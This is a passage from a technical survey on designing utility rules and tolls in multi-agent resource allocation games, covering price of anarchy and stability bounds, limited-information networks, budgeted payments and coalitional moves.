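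The same reasoning applies to welfare with diminishing returns. If all sensors can watch the same areas and each watches exactly one, the identical-interest design has a price of anarchy of 1, so no other design can improve on it. The exchange game does not meet this condition because its sensors have different options.

The benefit in singleton games depends on the players reaching a pure equilibrium. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* considers m players who each choose one of m identical machines at random. This is an equilibrium at every level of altruism. Its expected cost is 2m − 1, compared with m when each machine has one player, so the ratio approaches 2 as m grows.

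If a fraction α of the players is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria in the same singleton games is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α). When half of the players are altruistic, this bound is 1.2, compared with 1.33 when all are selfish.

For the best equilibrium, altruism helps even in the first two rows of the table. The paper bounds the price of stability in linear congestion games by 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as players go from selfish to fully altruistic. For fair cost sharing, the bound falls from 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n to 1. Fully altruistic players have no reason to leave the optimum, but they also have less reason than selfish players to leave some very poor allocations.

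### How close tolls come to the best algorithms

With increasing returns, even the best rule gives a poor guarantee. For congestion costs, good tolls reach the limit of what efficient algorithms can achieve. Paccagnan and Gairing proved that if all resources have the delay function ℓ, approximating the lowest total cost within any factor smaller than

max { E[N·ℓ(N)] / (x·ℓ(x)) }, over x = 1, 2, 3, …

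is NP-hard. As in the ratio that Barman and colleagues found for concave welfare, N follows a Poisson distribution with mean x. The result holds when ℓ never decreases and k·ℓ(k) is convex, and its proof also generalises Feige's construction.

For ℓ(k) = k, the average of N² is x² + x, so the expression equals 1 + 1/x. It is largest at x = 1, which gives a factor of 2. For polynomials of degree at most d, the factor is the Bell number with index d + 1, which counts the ways to divide d + 1 objects into groups. For d = 1 to 6, the factors are 2, 5, 15, 52, 203 and 877.

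Paccagnan and Gairing also designed efficiently computable tolls whose price of anarchy comes as close to this factor as desired. The operator first solves a convex optimisation problem in which drivers may split their traffic between routes and each road's cost is an average over a Poisson number of users. The resulting flows determine each road's toll function. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better result, even with full control over every driver, so letting drivers choose their own routes does not worsen the best worst-case guarantee achievable in polynomial time.

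These tolls are global, because the toll on one road depends on the rest of the network and on the routes available to the drivers. Local tolls don't use that information, but they perform almost as well when the degree is low. Their price of anarchy is 2.012 instead of 2 for affine delays and 5.101 instead of 5 for quadratic ones. At degree 6, the difference is about 10%.

The guarantees for both kinds of toll extend to coarse correlated equilibria, so they also apply to drivers who use no-regret learning. This also gives a central planner an efficient algorithm, which simulates such drivers under the global tolls for enough rounds and keeps the allocation with the lowest congestion cost. Paccagnan and Gairing show that the result always matches or improves on the best earlier guarantee for the problem.

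Real road networks are usually much easier than these worst cases, because most of a trip's duration does not depend on traffic. For affine delays αk + β, the hardness factor is 1 + q, where q is the largest value of α/(α + β) on any road. If every road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each driver on it, q is 1/11 and the factor is about 1.09. Paccagnan and Gairing found factors similarly close to 1 for standard test networks. They used a delay formula common in traffic engineering, whose congestion term grows with the fourth power of traffic but has a small coefficient.

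## What a better worst case costs

An optimal rule is designed only to limit the loss of welfare at the worst equilibrium. A designer may also care about welfare at the best equilibrium, or before the players reach an equilibrium. The ratio between welfare at the worst equilibrium and the best possible welfare depends on how the designer measures welfare. If players receive their credits as money, someone has to fund them.

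### The optimum may stop being an equilibrium

Under the identical-interest design, the optimum is always an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. Other rules may not have this property. Suppose that three sensors use the optimal three-player covering rule, which gives each sensor 1, 3/7 or 2/7 of a location's value when one, two or three sensors watch it. Each sensor can watch the harbour, worth 1, or its own private spot, worth 0.28. Welfare is highest, at 1.56, when one sensor watches the harbour and the other two watch their own spots. But a second sensor would receive 3/7 ≈ 0.43 at the harbour, so it moves there, and welfare falls to 1.28. The third would receive 2/7 ≈ 0.286, so it moves too, and welfare falls to 1. Each sensor receives more than 0.28 at the harbour whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for all three to watch it.

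Ramaswamy and colleagues studied covering problems in which each player chooses one resource and credits never rise with the number of users. They proved that the price of stability is exactly

1 + max { (j−1)·f(j) },

where j runs up to the largest number of players who can reach one resource. For the three-player rule this gives 11/7, which is also its price of anarchy. In the worst case, therefore, a designer who could pick the best equilibrium would do no better than one who had to accept the worst.

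The proof derives the upper bound by comparing the equilibrium a that maximises the potential φ with an optimum o in which no two players share a resource.

1. Let one player switch to its resource in o. If that resource already has users, let one of them switch to its own resource in o, and continue until someone reaches an empty resource or the one that the first player left.
2. Each resource in the middle of this chain gains one user and loses one, so φ changes only at the two ends. Since φ was at its maximum, the first player's credit in a is at least the full value of the empty resource at the end of the chain.
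3. Such chains together cover all the players. Adding them up shows that the players' total utility in a is at least the value of the resources covered only in o, plus one user's credit for each resource covered in both allocations.
4. A resource of value 1 with j users pays a total of j·f(j). If γ is the largest value of (j−1)·f(j), this total is at most γ + 1, and at most γ after subtracting one user's credit. Substituting these limits into step 3 gives W(o) ≤ (1 + γ)·W(a).

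A price of stability of 1 requires f(2), f(3) and all later credits to be zero, which is the marginal-contribution rule. Any improvement in the price of anarchy over that rule therefore raises the price of stability above 1. If the price of anarchy is 1 + χ, the exchange game requires f(2) ≥ 1 − χ. The price of stability is then at least 1 + f(2) ≥ 2 − χ, so the two prices add up to at least 3.

The rule that loses least uses the smallest credits compatible with the chosen χ:

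f(1) = 1, f(j+1) = max { j·f(j) − χ, 0 }.

For prices of anarchy between 1.6 and 2, this rule keeps the sum of the two prices at its minimum of 3. Below 1.6, credits for larger groups start to matter and the trade-off becomes much steeper. Lowering the price of anarchy from 1.6 to its limit of 1.582 raises the price of stability from 1.4 to 1.582. The short rule with credits of 1, 2/5 and 1/5 is thus a better compromise than Gairing's full rule for a designer who cares about both prices.

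The trade-off disappears when players have more information. In a second design by Ramaswamy and colleagues, each player checks whether a chain of displacements could reach an uncovered resource worth more than the best resource on its own list that no other player covers. Along the chain, the player takes someone's resource, that player takes another's, and so on until the last one moves to the uncovered resource. If such a chain exists, the player uses Gairing's credits, and otherwise it uses marginal contributions. This design has the same price of anarchy as Gairing's rule and a price of stability of 1. At an optimal allocation no such chain exists, because carrying it out would raise welfare, so everyone uses marginal contributions and nobody moves.

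In the covering town, sensor 2 is at the depot and can reach no uncovered place worth more than 1. But if it covered the bridge, sensor 1 could move from there to the harbour, which is worth 100. Sensor 2 therefore uses Gairing's credits and joins sensor 1 at the bridge. Sensor 1 then uses marginal contributions and moves to the harbour, which produces the optimum. Sensor 2 needed one number from outside its range to do this, and Ramaswamy and colleagues left open whether less information would be enough.

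Even without this information, the loss of stability matters only if the players can find the best equilibrium. Log-linear learning finds it under the identical-interest design, but can be very slow. A designer can also use two rules in turn. The players first reach an equilibrium under Gairing's rule, which guarantees at least 63% of the optimal welfare. They then make improving moves under marginal contributions, which can only raise welfare. In the three-sensor example, two sensors move from the harbour to their own spots in the second phase, which restores the optimum.

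### Welfare after one round

A guarantee about equilibria is of little use to players who must stop before reaching one. In *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games*, Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2022) let players enter an empty system and make best responses in a fixed order. They compared the lowest welfare that can result after a given number of rounds with the optimal welfare.

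For welfare with diminishing returns and curvature up to c, the best rules limit this ratio to 1/(1 − c/2) after one round, compared with 1 + c for the identical-interest design. The relative difference is largest at c = 1/2, where the ratios are 1.33 and 1.5. At c = 1 both are 2, but other rules still do better than the identical-interest design for some welfare functions with this curvature. If the first two users of a resource each add 1 and later ones add nothing, credits of 1, 0.6 and 0 give a ratio of 1.8, compared with 2 for the identical-interest design. If the first ten users each add 1 and later ones add nothing, the best ratio is 1.63.

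The rule with the lowest price of anarchy can do badly in the first round. Suppose ten sensors use Gairing's credits for an unlimited number of players. All can watch the harbour, worth 1, and sensor i also has a private spot worth slightly less than f(i). When sensor i enters, i − 1 others are already at the harbour. It joins them because it would receive f(i) there, slightly more than at its private spot. After one round all ten are at the harbour and welfare is 1, while the optimum is about 3.35. With a thousand sensors the optimum is about 6.1. The ratio of optimum to welfare has no upper limit because the sum of the credits grows without bound, though only logarithmically.

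A second round recovers most of the lost welfare. Sensor 1 now receives 0.06 at the harbour, so it leaves for its spot worth almost 1. The next four sensors also leave. Welfare rises to 2.99, and the sensors are at an equilibrium.

Konda and colleagues nevertheless proved that no rule can improve on 1/(1 − c/2) after any fixed number of rounds. Their example for covering problems with f(2) between 0 and 1 has two sensors. Sensor 1 can watch area A or B, each worth 1, and sensor 2 can watch A or an area D worth f(2). If sensor 1 takes A, sensor 2 gets the same utility from joining it as from watching D. Sensor 2 may stay at D until the last round and then join A, which leaves welfare at 1 when the optimum is 2. This outcome requires an exact tie and an unlucky stopping time. If D is worth slightly less, sensor 2 joins A at once, sensor 1 moves to B in the second round, and welfare reaches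 2. The theorem is therefore not a reason to stop after one round when a designer can run several.

For covering problems, Konda and colleagues also found the rules that do best after one round at a given price of anarchy. These rules follow the same recursion as the rules that give the best price of stability, so one family of rules gives the best trade-off between the price of anarchy and both the one-round result and the price of stability. The ratio after one round is 1 plus the sum of all the credits, minus the smallest credit. The table assumes an unlimited number of players, and its price of stability applies when each player chooses one resource.

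| Credits for 1, 2, 3, … users | Price of anarchy | Price of stability | Ratio after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (same equilibria as identical interest) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| 1, 1/3, 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| 1, 0.41, 0.23, 0.10, 0 | 1.59 | 1.46 | 2.74 |
| Gairing's rule | 1.58 | 1.58 | unbounded |
| Equal share | 2 | 2 | unbounded |

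In large systems, equal shares do worse than marginal contributions in two columns and equally well in the others. For a covering problem that allows only one round, the identical-interest design is the best choice.

Starting from an empty system changes the comparison more when returns are increasing. Konda and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio after one round is w(n)/n, the same as the lowest price of anarchy. Any rule attains it if f(1) = 1, credits never fall, and f(1) + … + f(j) never exceeds w(j). The marginal-contribution rule meets these conditions because its credits add up to exactly w(j). With quadratic welfare and twenty players, the identical-interest design therefore has a ratio of at most 20 after one round from an empty system, although its worst equilibrium has a ratio of 39. Later improving moves cannot lower welfare, so the bound of 20 still holds after them.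 A designer who controls the starting point can thus avoid the equilibria that give this design its poor worst-case ratio under increasing returns.

Konda and colleagues also simulated 100 random systems of twenty sensors, each with a 50% chance of detecting an event in an area it watched. After one round, the rule designed for one round did better in its worst instance than the identical-interest design and the equilibrium-optimal rule did in theirs. The three differed little on average, and welfare hardly changed after the second round.

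### What the ratio measures

The price of anarchy measures performance in the worst game in a class, which a designer may never encounter. In the simulations of vehicles and targets, the identical-interest design had the poorest worst run but the best median. This is a reason to compute typical performance as well, but a designer can only optimise an average if they know what typical instances look like.

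The ratio also depends on where the designer sets the zero of welfare or cost. In the two-driver example with a price of anarchy of 3, the poor equilibrium takes 6 minutes in total and the optimum takes 2. If each driver must first spend 10 minutes on an access road, the totals become 26 and 22, and the ratio falls to 1.18, even though the drivers make the same choices and still waste 4 minutes.

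This makes the size of the number hard to interpret but does not by itself reverse the ranking of two utility rules. If a designer adds a fixed constant to the welfare of every distributed welfare game, the price of anarchy stays the same, because the class contains games with arbitrarily large resource values, in which the constant is negligible. If the designer instead adds each game's optimal welfare, prices of anarchy of 2 and 1.58 fall to 1.33 and 1.23, but their order does not change.

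The ranking can change when the players are people and social welfare is built from their own costs. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each traveller's actual cost falls below their reservation cost, the level at which they would give up the trip. It combines these savings into one number and divides its value at the optimum by its value at the worst equilibrium. An access road raises the actual and reservation costs equally, so it doesn't change this ratio.

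How to combine the savings depends on which comparisons between people the planner accepts. If a unit of cost means the same for everyone, the planner can add the savings up, or look only at the worst-off traveller. If each person's costs have their own unit, the planner has to multiply the savings, because a change of one person's unit then cancels out of the ratio. In an example with two travellers, the choice determines which toll looks better:

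| What the planner compares | Ratio without a toll | Ratio with a toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of savings | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Product of savings | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Savings of the worst-off traveller | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The same researchers modelled 14,178 trips on a simplified road network of Zurich, with business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers who value time differently. When welfare was measured as a sum, raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre made the equilibrium considerably more efficient. For the worst-off group, no toll in the range they tested was better than charging nothing.

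The new measure replaces the arbitrary offset with a reservation cost, and the result can depend heavily on that cost. In the two-driver example, a reservation cost of 10 minutes per driver gives total savings of 18 minutes at the optimum and 14 at the poor equilibrium, a ratio of 1.29. With a reservation cost of 4 minutes per driver, the savings are 6 and 2, and the ratio is 3.

A 2026 follow-up by Shilov and colleagues develops the product version of the ratio for players who maximise utility. In their example, two players receive 2 each at the equilibrium but could receive 3 each, so the usual ratio of sums is 6/4 = 1.5. Measuring player 1's utility in a unit one third as large changes this ratio to 13/8, because a different outcome now has the highest sum. The ratio of products stays at 9/4. The researchers also proved a bound for games in which each player chooses one resource and gets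 less utility from it as more players use it. If the users of a resource split a fixed value equally, the geometric mean of all players' utilities at any equilibrium is at least half its highest possible value. The bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria if the mean uses the players' expected utilities.

Shilov and colleagues warn that a design optimised for the usual ratio depends on units, as the ratio itself does. The warning applies to tolls for people, but hardly to distributed welfare games, where the designer measures W directly instead of adding up the players' utilities. Neither paper re-ranks the utility rules for these games, and their results give no reason to change the order.

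### Paying from a fixed budget

A designer can choose credits freely when they are just numbers in memory, but has less freedom when the players are people or firms that incur real costs. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform with a budget B that seeks contributions such as videos or datasets. Each contributor has a private cost of taking part and decides whether to do so. The platform can observe who takes part but not their costs. Its payments must be nonnegative and total at most B.

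Doubling all payments now changes behaviour, because it makes more people willing to join, and it may break the budget. Paying every contributor the full value of the platform, as the identical-interest design would, is generally impossible. Marginal contributions are still available in a scaled form. If S is the set of participants and v(S) its value to the platform, contributor i receives

B · [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S).

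When v is submodular and monotone, the marginal contributions sum to at most v(S), so the payments stay within the budget. If every cost is below B, a pure equilibrium also exists, because each move that benefits a contributor raises the potential v(S) · Π(1 − cᵢ/B), where cᵢ is contributor i's cost and the product is over the participants.

The price of anarchy compares the equilibrium with the most valuable set whose total cost fits the budget, which only someone who knew all the costs could select. If no single cost exceeds a fraction λ of the budget, it is at most (2 − λ)/(1 − λ), which is 2.11 for λ = 0.1 and approaches 2 as λ shrinks. The proof takes three steps:

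1. A contributor i who stays out at the equilibrium S would not earn its cost by joining. Rearranging the payment formula shows that it would add at most v(S) · (cᵢ/B)/(1 − λ).
2. The costs of the contributors in the optimal set sum to at most B, so what they would add one by one to S sums to at most v(S)/(1 − λ).
3. By diminishing returns, the optimal value is at most v(S) plus this sum.

A small example comes close to the bound. A platform has a budget of $10,000 and one contributor who costs nothing and is worth 1. A hundred others are each worth 0.01 and cost $100. Hiring everyone would use the whole budget and produce a value of 2. But the first of the hundred to join would receive $10,000 × 0.01/1.01, or about $99, which is less than the $100 cost, and later ones would receive even less. All of them stay out, so the free contributor collects the entire budget and the value is 1.

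No redesign of the payments can do much better. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule that ignores costs guarantees a ratio below 2, even when values add up and every cost is small. Such a rule must make the same payments whatever the costs are. In their construction, the rule must allow a certain equilibrium under one set of costs, and that equilibrium is far from optimal under another set. Redesign lowered the price of anarchy from 2 to 1.58 in covering games with free credits, but here scaled marginal contributions are already as good as any deterministic rule that ignores costs, in the limit of small costs.

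In distributed welfare games, the Shapley value is the equal-share rule and guarantees a pure equilibrium. It also loses this guarantee when used to divide a fixed budget, where contributors can have no pure equilibrium even when every cost is a small part of the budget. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that contributors who use no-regret learning still reach a ratio close to 2 under either rule. This matters because finding a pure equilibrium under marginal contributions is PLS-complete, as in general congestion games.

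Large individual costs make the problem harder. A single contributor whose cost equals the whole budget may be indifferent to joining and stay out, leaving the platform with nothing. Even if indifferent contributors always act in the platform's favour, the ratio under any deterministic rule can grow in proportion to √n for n contributors. A platform can avoid this by choosing at random between scaled marginal contributions and a rule that selects a single contributor, which gives a ratio of 3 for every monotone submodular value function. If each contributor chooses among several possible contributions, not just whether to join, the best ratio for submodular values grows with the logarithm of the total number of options. This happens even with one contributor and additive values, so the loss comes from the unknown costs, not from a failure to coordinate.

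## When players cannot see everyone, or can move together

So far, the comparison between shared welfare and other rules has assumed that players can count all the users of each resource within their reach and move one at a time. If players see less, the marginal contribution rule can become the best one for covering problems, where it otherwise does worse than Gairing's rule. If players can move in groups, they can leave bad equilibria without any change to their goal.

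### Information networks

An information network lists, for each player i, the set Mᵢ of players whose actions i can observe. Links may be missing because of failures, jamming or the cost of communication. Player i's utility is then

Uᵢ(a) = Σ vᵣ · fᵢ(number of players in Mᵢ who chose r), summed over the resources r in aᵢ.

Player i always belongs to Mᵢ, and the designer may give different players different rules. A player that cannot see everyone cannot evaluate W(a), so the designer cannot use the identical-interest design. The closest substitute is the marginal-contribution rule, applied only to the players it sees. In a covering problem, this rule gives a player the full value of a resource if it sees no other user there, and nothing if it does.

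Singh and Brown extended the linear program for the price of anarchy to any network. They group players who see the same players and are seen by the same players into classes, and give each class its own multiplier. The program grows quickly with the number of classes. It has about 140,000 constraints for three classes of five players each, compared with 452 for fifteen players who all see one another.

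### One missing observation

Suppose sensor 1 can watch only the bridge, worth 10, while sensor 2 can watch the bridge or the depot, worth 9.9. If sensor 2 cannot see sensor 1, it counts itself as the only user wherever it goes. It compares 10 · f(1) with 9.9 · f(1) and chooses the bridge, whatever f is. Both sensors then watch the bridge and welfare is 10, although it would be 19.9 if sensor 2 watched the depot.

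This is why, as Singh and Brown proved, no rule for covering problems guarantees more than half the optimum if even one player cannot see one other player. The price of anarchy is then at least 2, compared with 1.58 for Gairing's rule when everyone sees everyone. The limit assumes that the two players might share a resource. If their action sets have no resource in common, the missing link changes neither player's utility.

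The marginal-contribution rule attains a price of 2 as long as, in every pair of players, at least one sees the other. A short argument shows why:

1. At an equilibrium a, at most one user of each resource receives credit for it. If two users received credit, neither would see the other. The players' total utility is therefore at most W(a).
2. A player that switches alone to its action in the optimum o receives the full value of every resource there that nobody uses in a. Summed over all players, this is at least W(o) − W(a).
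3. Nobody gains by switching, so W(a) ≥ W(o) − W(a), and the optimum is at most 2W(a).

On such a network with at least one missing link, no other rule has a better guarantee, so the advantage of redesign disappears.

### Blind and isolated players

A blind player sees nobody else, but others see it. An isolated player sees nobody and nobody sees it. The remaining players, whom Singh and Brown call normal, see everyone except the isolated ones. If κ of the n players are blind or isolated, no rule for covering problems guarantees more than

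max { 1/(1+κ), 1/n }

of the optimum. For κ < n, the bad game puts all κ of them on an area worth 1, together with a normal player who has no alternative. Each of the κ players could watch a separate area worth almost 1, but none of them can observe a reason to leave. Welfare is 1 when it could be almost 1 + κ.

The marginal-contribution rule attains this bound if at least one player is blind. Singh and colleagues found this numerically for networks with blind players before Singh and Brown proved it. If all κ players are isolated, the rule guarantees only max{1/(2+κ), 1/n}. This guarantee is weaker because normal players cannot see isolated players, so a normal player can receive full credit for an area that an isolated player already covers. Normal players can see a blind player and receive nothing for joining it.

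Gairing's credits do better in that case. The constraints of Singh and Brown's linear program give the following prices of anarchy when there are many normal players:

| Covering problem | Marginal contribution | Gairing's credits |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 2 | 1.58 |
| One blind player | 2 | 2.58 |
| One isolated player | 3 | 2.58 |
| Three blind players | 4 | 4.58 |
| Three isolated players | 5 | 4.58 |

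Gairing's credit for joining a covered area helps only if a player already there responds by leaving. A blind player never notices the newcomer, so the credit attracts others to its area without any benefit. Isolated players do not cause this problem. The normal players cannot see them but do see one another, so redesign still helps within that group.

Whole groups of players can also lose contact with each other. Singh and Brown showed that their bounds then depend on the number of groups, not the number of players. If a thousand sensors split into two groups, and each sensor can see everyone in its own group but no one in the other, the marginal-contribution rule still guarantees a third of the optimum, and no rule guarantees more than half.

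Similar bounds hold when players choose once, in a fixed order, and each adds as much welfare as it can given the earlier choices it sees. *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information* (2017) shows that, for welfare with diminishing returns, this procedure guarantees 1/n of the optimum even if no player sees any earlier choice, since the best single action is worth at least that much. If players see some earlier choices, let ω be the size of the largest set in which each player sees the choices of all earlier members. These players attain at least half of their own optimum and the others at least 1/(n − ω) of theirs, so the overall optimum is at most 2 + n − ω times the welfare achieved. With κ isolated players, this factor is 2 + κ, the same as for equilibria under marginal contributions.

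### Increasing returns: no observation needed

When returns increase, missing links do not affect the best guarantee. If every player can see all the others, the lowest price of anarchy is w(n)/n, and the rule f(j) = 1, which ignores all other players, achieves it. Singh and Brown proved that w(n)/n is still the lowest, and that the same rule still achieves it, on every network, even if the designer can give each player a different rule.

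Observing other players cannot help in the game that establishes the lower limit, because each player chooses between a private resource and an empty common one and so has nobody to observe. The rule f(j) = 1 always leads to a pure equilibrium, and its guarantee still holds if links fail after the designer has chosen the rule.

The marginal-contribution rule can even perform better when players cannot see one another. With quadratic welfare and twenty players, its price of anarchy is 39 when every player sees all the others. If nobody can see anyone else, each player receives only w(1) − w(0) = 1 per unit of value, and the price of anarchy falls to 20, the best possible.

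### Using the full-information rule after links fail

A designer often doesn't know in advance which links will fail, so Singh and Brown tested the optimal rule for full observation on networks with blind and isolated players. They used the welfare functions w(j) = j^d, where d = 0 is the covering case and d = 1 is linear. The rule stayed close to the best possible guarantee for each network. It did better than marginal contributions at d = 0.75 but worse at d = 0.25. With two blind players among fifteen, its remaining disadvantage shrank as d rose, and with five blind players it was too small to see at any d.

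The rules' guarantees must converge as more players become blind, because a blind player uses only one value of its rule, f(1). If all n players are blind, every rule with f(1) > 0 has a price of anarchy of n/w(n) under diminishing returns. For fifteen players, this is 1.97 at d = 0.75 and 15 in a covering problem. Near the covering case, the choice of rule matters more when only a few players are blind. With one blind player and many normal ones, Gairing's rule guarantees 39% of the optimum, while marginal contributions guarantee 50%. A designer who expects one-way failures in a covering problem therefore has a reason to use marginal contributions from the start.

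In all these tests, the best guarantee was higher with blind players than with the same number of isolated ones. Singh and Brown leave open whether more observation always improves the best guarantee.

### Networks without a pure equilibrium

All the results for networks concern pure equilibria, which may not exist when players see different sets of others. Suppose three sensors choose between two areas worth 1 each. Sensor 1 sees only sensor 2, sensor 2 sees only sensor 3, and sensor 3 sees only sensor 1. Under marginal contributions, a sensor gets 1 if it chooses a different area from the sensor it sees, and 0 otherwise. With only two areas, at least one sensor always shares an area with the sensor it sees, so it can gain by moving.

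In every pair of these sensors, one sees the other, so the theorem guarantees at least half the optimal welfare at any pure equilibrium. This game has no pure equilibrium, so the guarantee does not bound the sensors' welfare. They still do well, because once both areas are covered, they stay covered while the sensors keep moving. In other games without a pure equilibrium, welfare might be poor.

Singh and Brown count a game without a pure equilibrium as having no loss, so on some networks a rule could score well because its bad games have no pure equilibrium. This cannot happen on networks of blind, isolated and normal players, because the blind and isolated players settle on their best actions and the others then play an ordinary congestion game around them. For other networks, Singh and Brown suggest studying the long-run behaviour of learning players instead.

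### Groups that move together

Letting players change their actions jointly, while keeping their goal the same, can also remove poor equilibria of the identical-interest design. In the covering town, two sensors that move together go directly from a welfare of 102 to the optimum of 201. Two robots at the less valuable crate can likewise move together to the more valuable one.

An allocation is a k-strong equilibrium if no group of up to k players can raise W by changing actions together. With k = 1 this is an ordinary equilibrium, and with k = n it is the optimum. The k-strong price of anarchy is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst k-strong equilibrium. It never rises with k, because every equilibrium for a larger k is also an equilibrium for a smaller one. A k-strong equilibrium always exists, since no group can improve on the optimum.

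The shared goal matters here because, when players have separate utilities, a group normally moves only if every member gains, and an equilibrium that withstands all such moves may not exist. In *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013) studied games with monotone welfare in which each player's utility is at least its marginal contribution. They proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2 if groups of every size can form. That is a large improvement in games whose ordinary price of anarchy is very high, but players who all maximise W would reach the optimum.

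*Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact k-strong price of anarchy for distributed welfare games with a linear program. The program uses the same resource types as the one for single moves, but it has one equilibrium condition for each group size up to k, averaged over all groups of that size. To show that the result is still exact with this averaging, the paper constructs a worst-case game that repeats the rings of resources for every possible order of the players, so that all groups of the same size are in the same position.

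### How much larger groups help

For covering problems, the answer has a simple form:

2 − (k − 1)/(n − 1).

This is Filmus and Ward's bound for ordinary local search that exchanges up to k sets, applied to players. To derive it, let a be a k-strong equilibrium and o an optimum. Let E be the value of resources covered only in a, O the value of those covered only in o, and B the value of those covered in both. Suppose a randomly chosen group of k players switches to its actions in o.

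1. A resource counted in O gains a user with probability at least k/n.
2. A resource counted in E loses all its users with probability at most k/n.
3. A resource counted in B can lose coverage only if a player who uses it in a switches while a different player who would use it in o stays put. The probability is at most (k/n) · (n−k)/(n−1).
4. No group can raise welfare, so the average gain is at most the average loss, which gives O ≤ E + B · (n−k)/(n−1).
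5. Adding B to both sides gives W(o) ≤ [1 + (n−k)/(n−1)] · W(a), which is the formula above.

A game with four sensors and groups of two attains the bound. Sensor 4 watches three areas worth 1 each and could instead watch two other areas worth 1 each. The other three sensors watch worthless spots, but each could take over one of sensor 4's areas. If sensor 4 moves together with one of them, welfare stays at 3, because two areas lose coverage and two gain it. The optimum is 5, so the ratio is 5/3.

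The same averaging gives exact formulas for two other cases. With quadratic welfare, the k-strong price of anarchy is 2n/k − 1. In congestion games with affine delays where every driver minimises the total cost, it is 3 − 2(k − 1)/(n − 1). The table shows the values for twenty players. Its last row shows the best values that local utility rules or tolls can achieve, either for large systems or for twenty players.

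| Largest group, k | Covering | Quadratic welfare | Affine delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 39 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 19 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 7 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 3 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best local rule, single moves | 1.58 | 20 | 2.01 |

Under quadratic welfare, letting players move in pairs improves the guarantee more than any choice of f does. If all twenty players are on one resource, a single player will move to an empty resource only if it is worth more than 39 times as much, but a pair will move if it is worth more than 19 times as much. In covering problems, moving in pairs barely helps, and players with shared welfare would have to move in groups of nine to match the guarantee of Gairing's rule with single moves.

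Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, asked how much collaboration altruistic drivers need to outperform selfish ones, whose price of anarchy is 2.5. For twenty drivers and affine delays, their formula gives groups of six, while groups of eleven are enough to beat the best local tolls. The researchers argue that local decision-making itself causes much of the inefficiency in these games, since even the best local objective has a price of anarchy of about 2.01.

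### What the coordination costs

These guarantees require that any k players can coordinate, not just the members of fixed teams. If twenty sensors form two permanent teams of ten, each team acts like a single player, and a covering problem with only two players can have a price of anarchy of 2. Overlapping groups avoid this because a player can coordinate with different partners on different moves.

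The number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. If each of twenty players has two actions, checking every player once takes about 40 evaluations of W. Checking every group of nine separately takes 167,960 × 2⁹, or about 86 million. There are only about a million allocations in total, so a central computer could find the optimum with less work. With ten actions per player, checking every group of nine takes fewer evaluations than a full central search, but still about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ for one round, while checking every pair takes 19,000.

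Ferguson and colleagues bounded the work needed to reach a k-strong equilibrium when groups take turns. If each player has at most m actions, the number of evaluations is at most proportional to

mⁿ · [1/(1 − 1/m)]ᵏ.

For ten actions, each increase in k multiplies this bound by only 1.11. But the bound is very large even for single moves, because it includes the factor mⁿ, which is the number of allocations. It therefore doesn't show that the procedure is faster than trying every allocation.

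Players may have to stop before they reach an equilibrium, so the researchers also bounded the welfare players achieve before then. In their procedure, a random group makes a best response at each step. If the designer chooses the probabilities of the different group sizes well, the average expected welfare over T steps is at least (T − 1)/(2T) times the welfare that the k-strong price guarantees. As T grows, this bound approaches half the guarantee for equilibria.

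The researchers simulated the procedure in 100 random systems of 25 players and 100 resources, with groups of one to five players. A resource's welfare rose as users were added, up to five, and then fell. For the same number of moves, larger groups reached higher welfare, early on and in the long run. When the researchers counted evaluations of W instead of moves, small groups reached moderate welfare with fewer evaluations, but larger groups reached high welfare much more often.

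### Changing the goal and the moves together

A designer can also let groups maximise a substitute for W. The substitute is again a sum over resources, where each term depends on how many players use that resource. Ferguson and colleagues give one linear program that finds such a function with a guaranteed k-strong price of anarchy, and another that bounds the best guarantee any such function could achieve. The two results agree at k = 1 and k = n, and are often close for other values of k.

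In their examples with twenty players, the redesigned function often gave a much better guarantee than W for groups of intermediate size. This advantage must disappear when all players can move together, because they already reach the optimum by maximising W.
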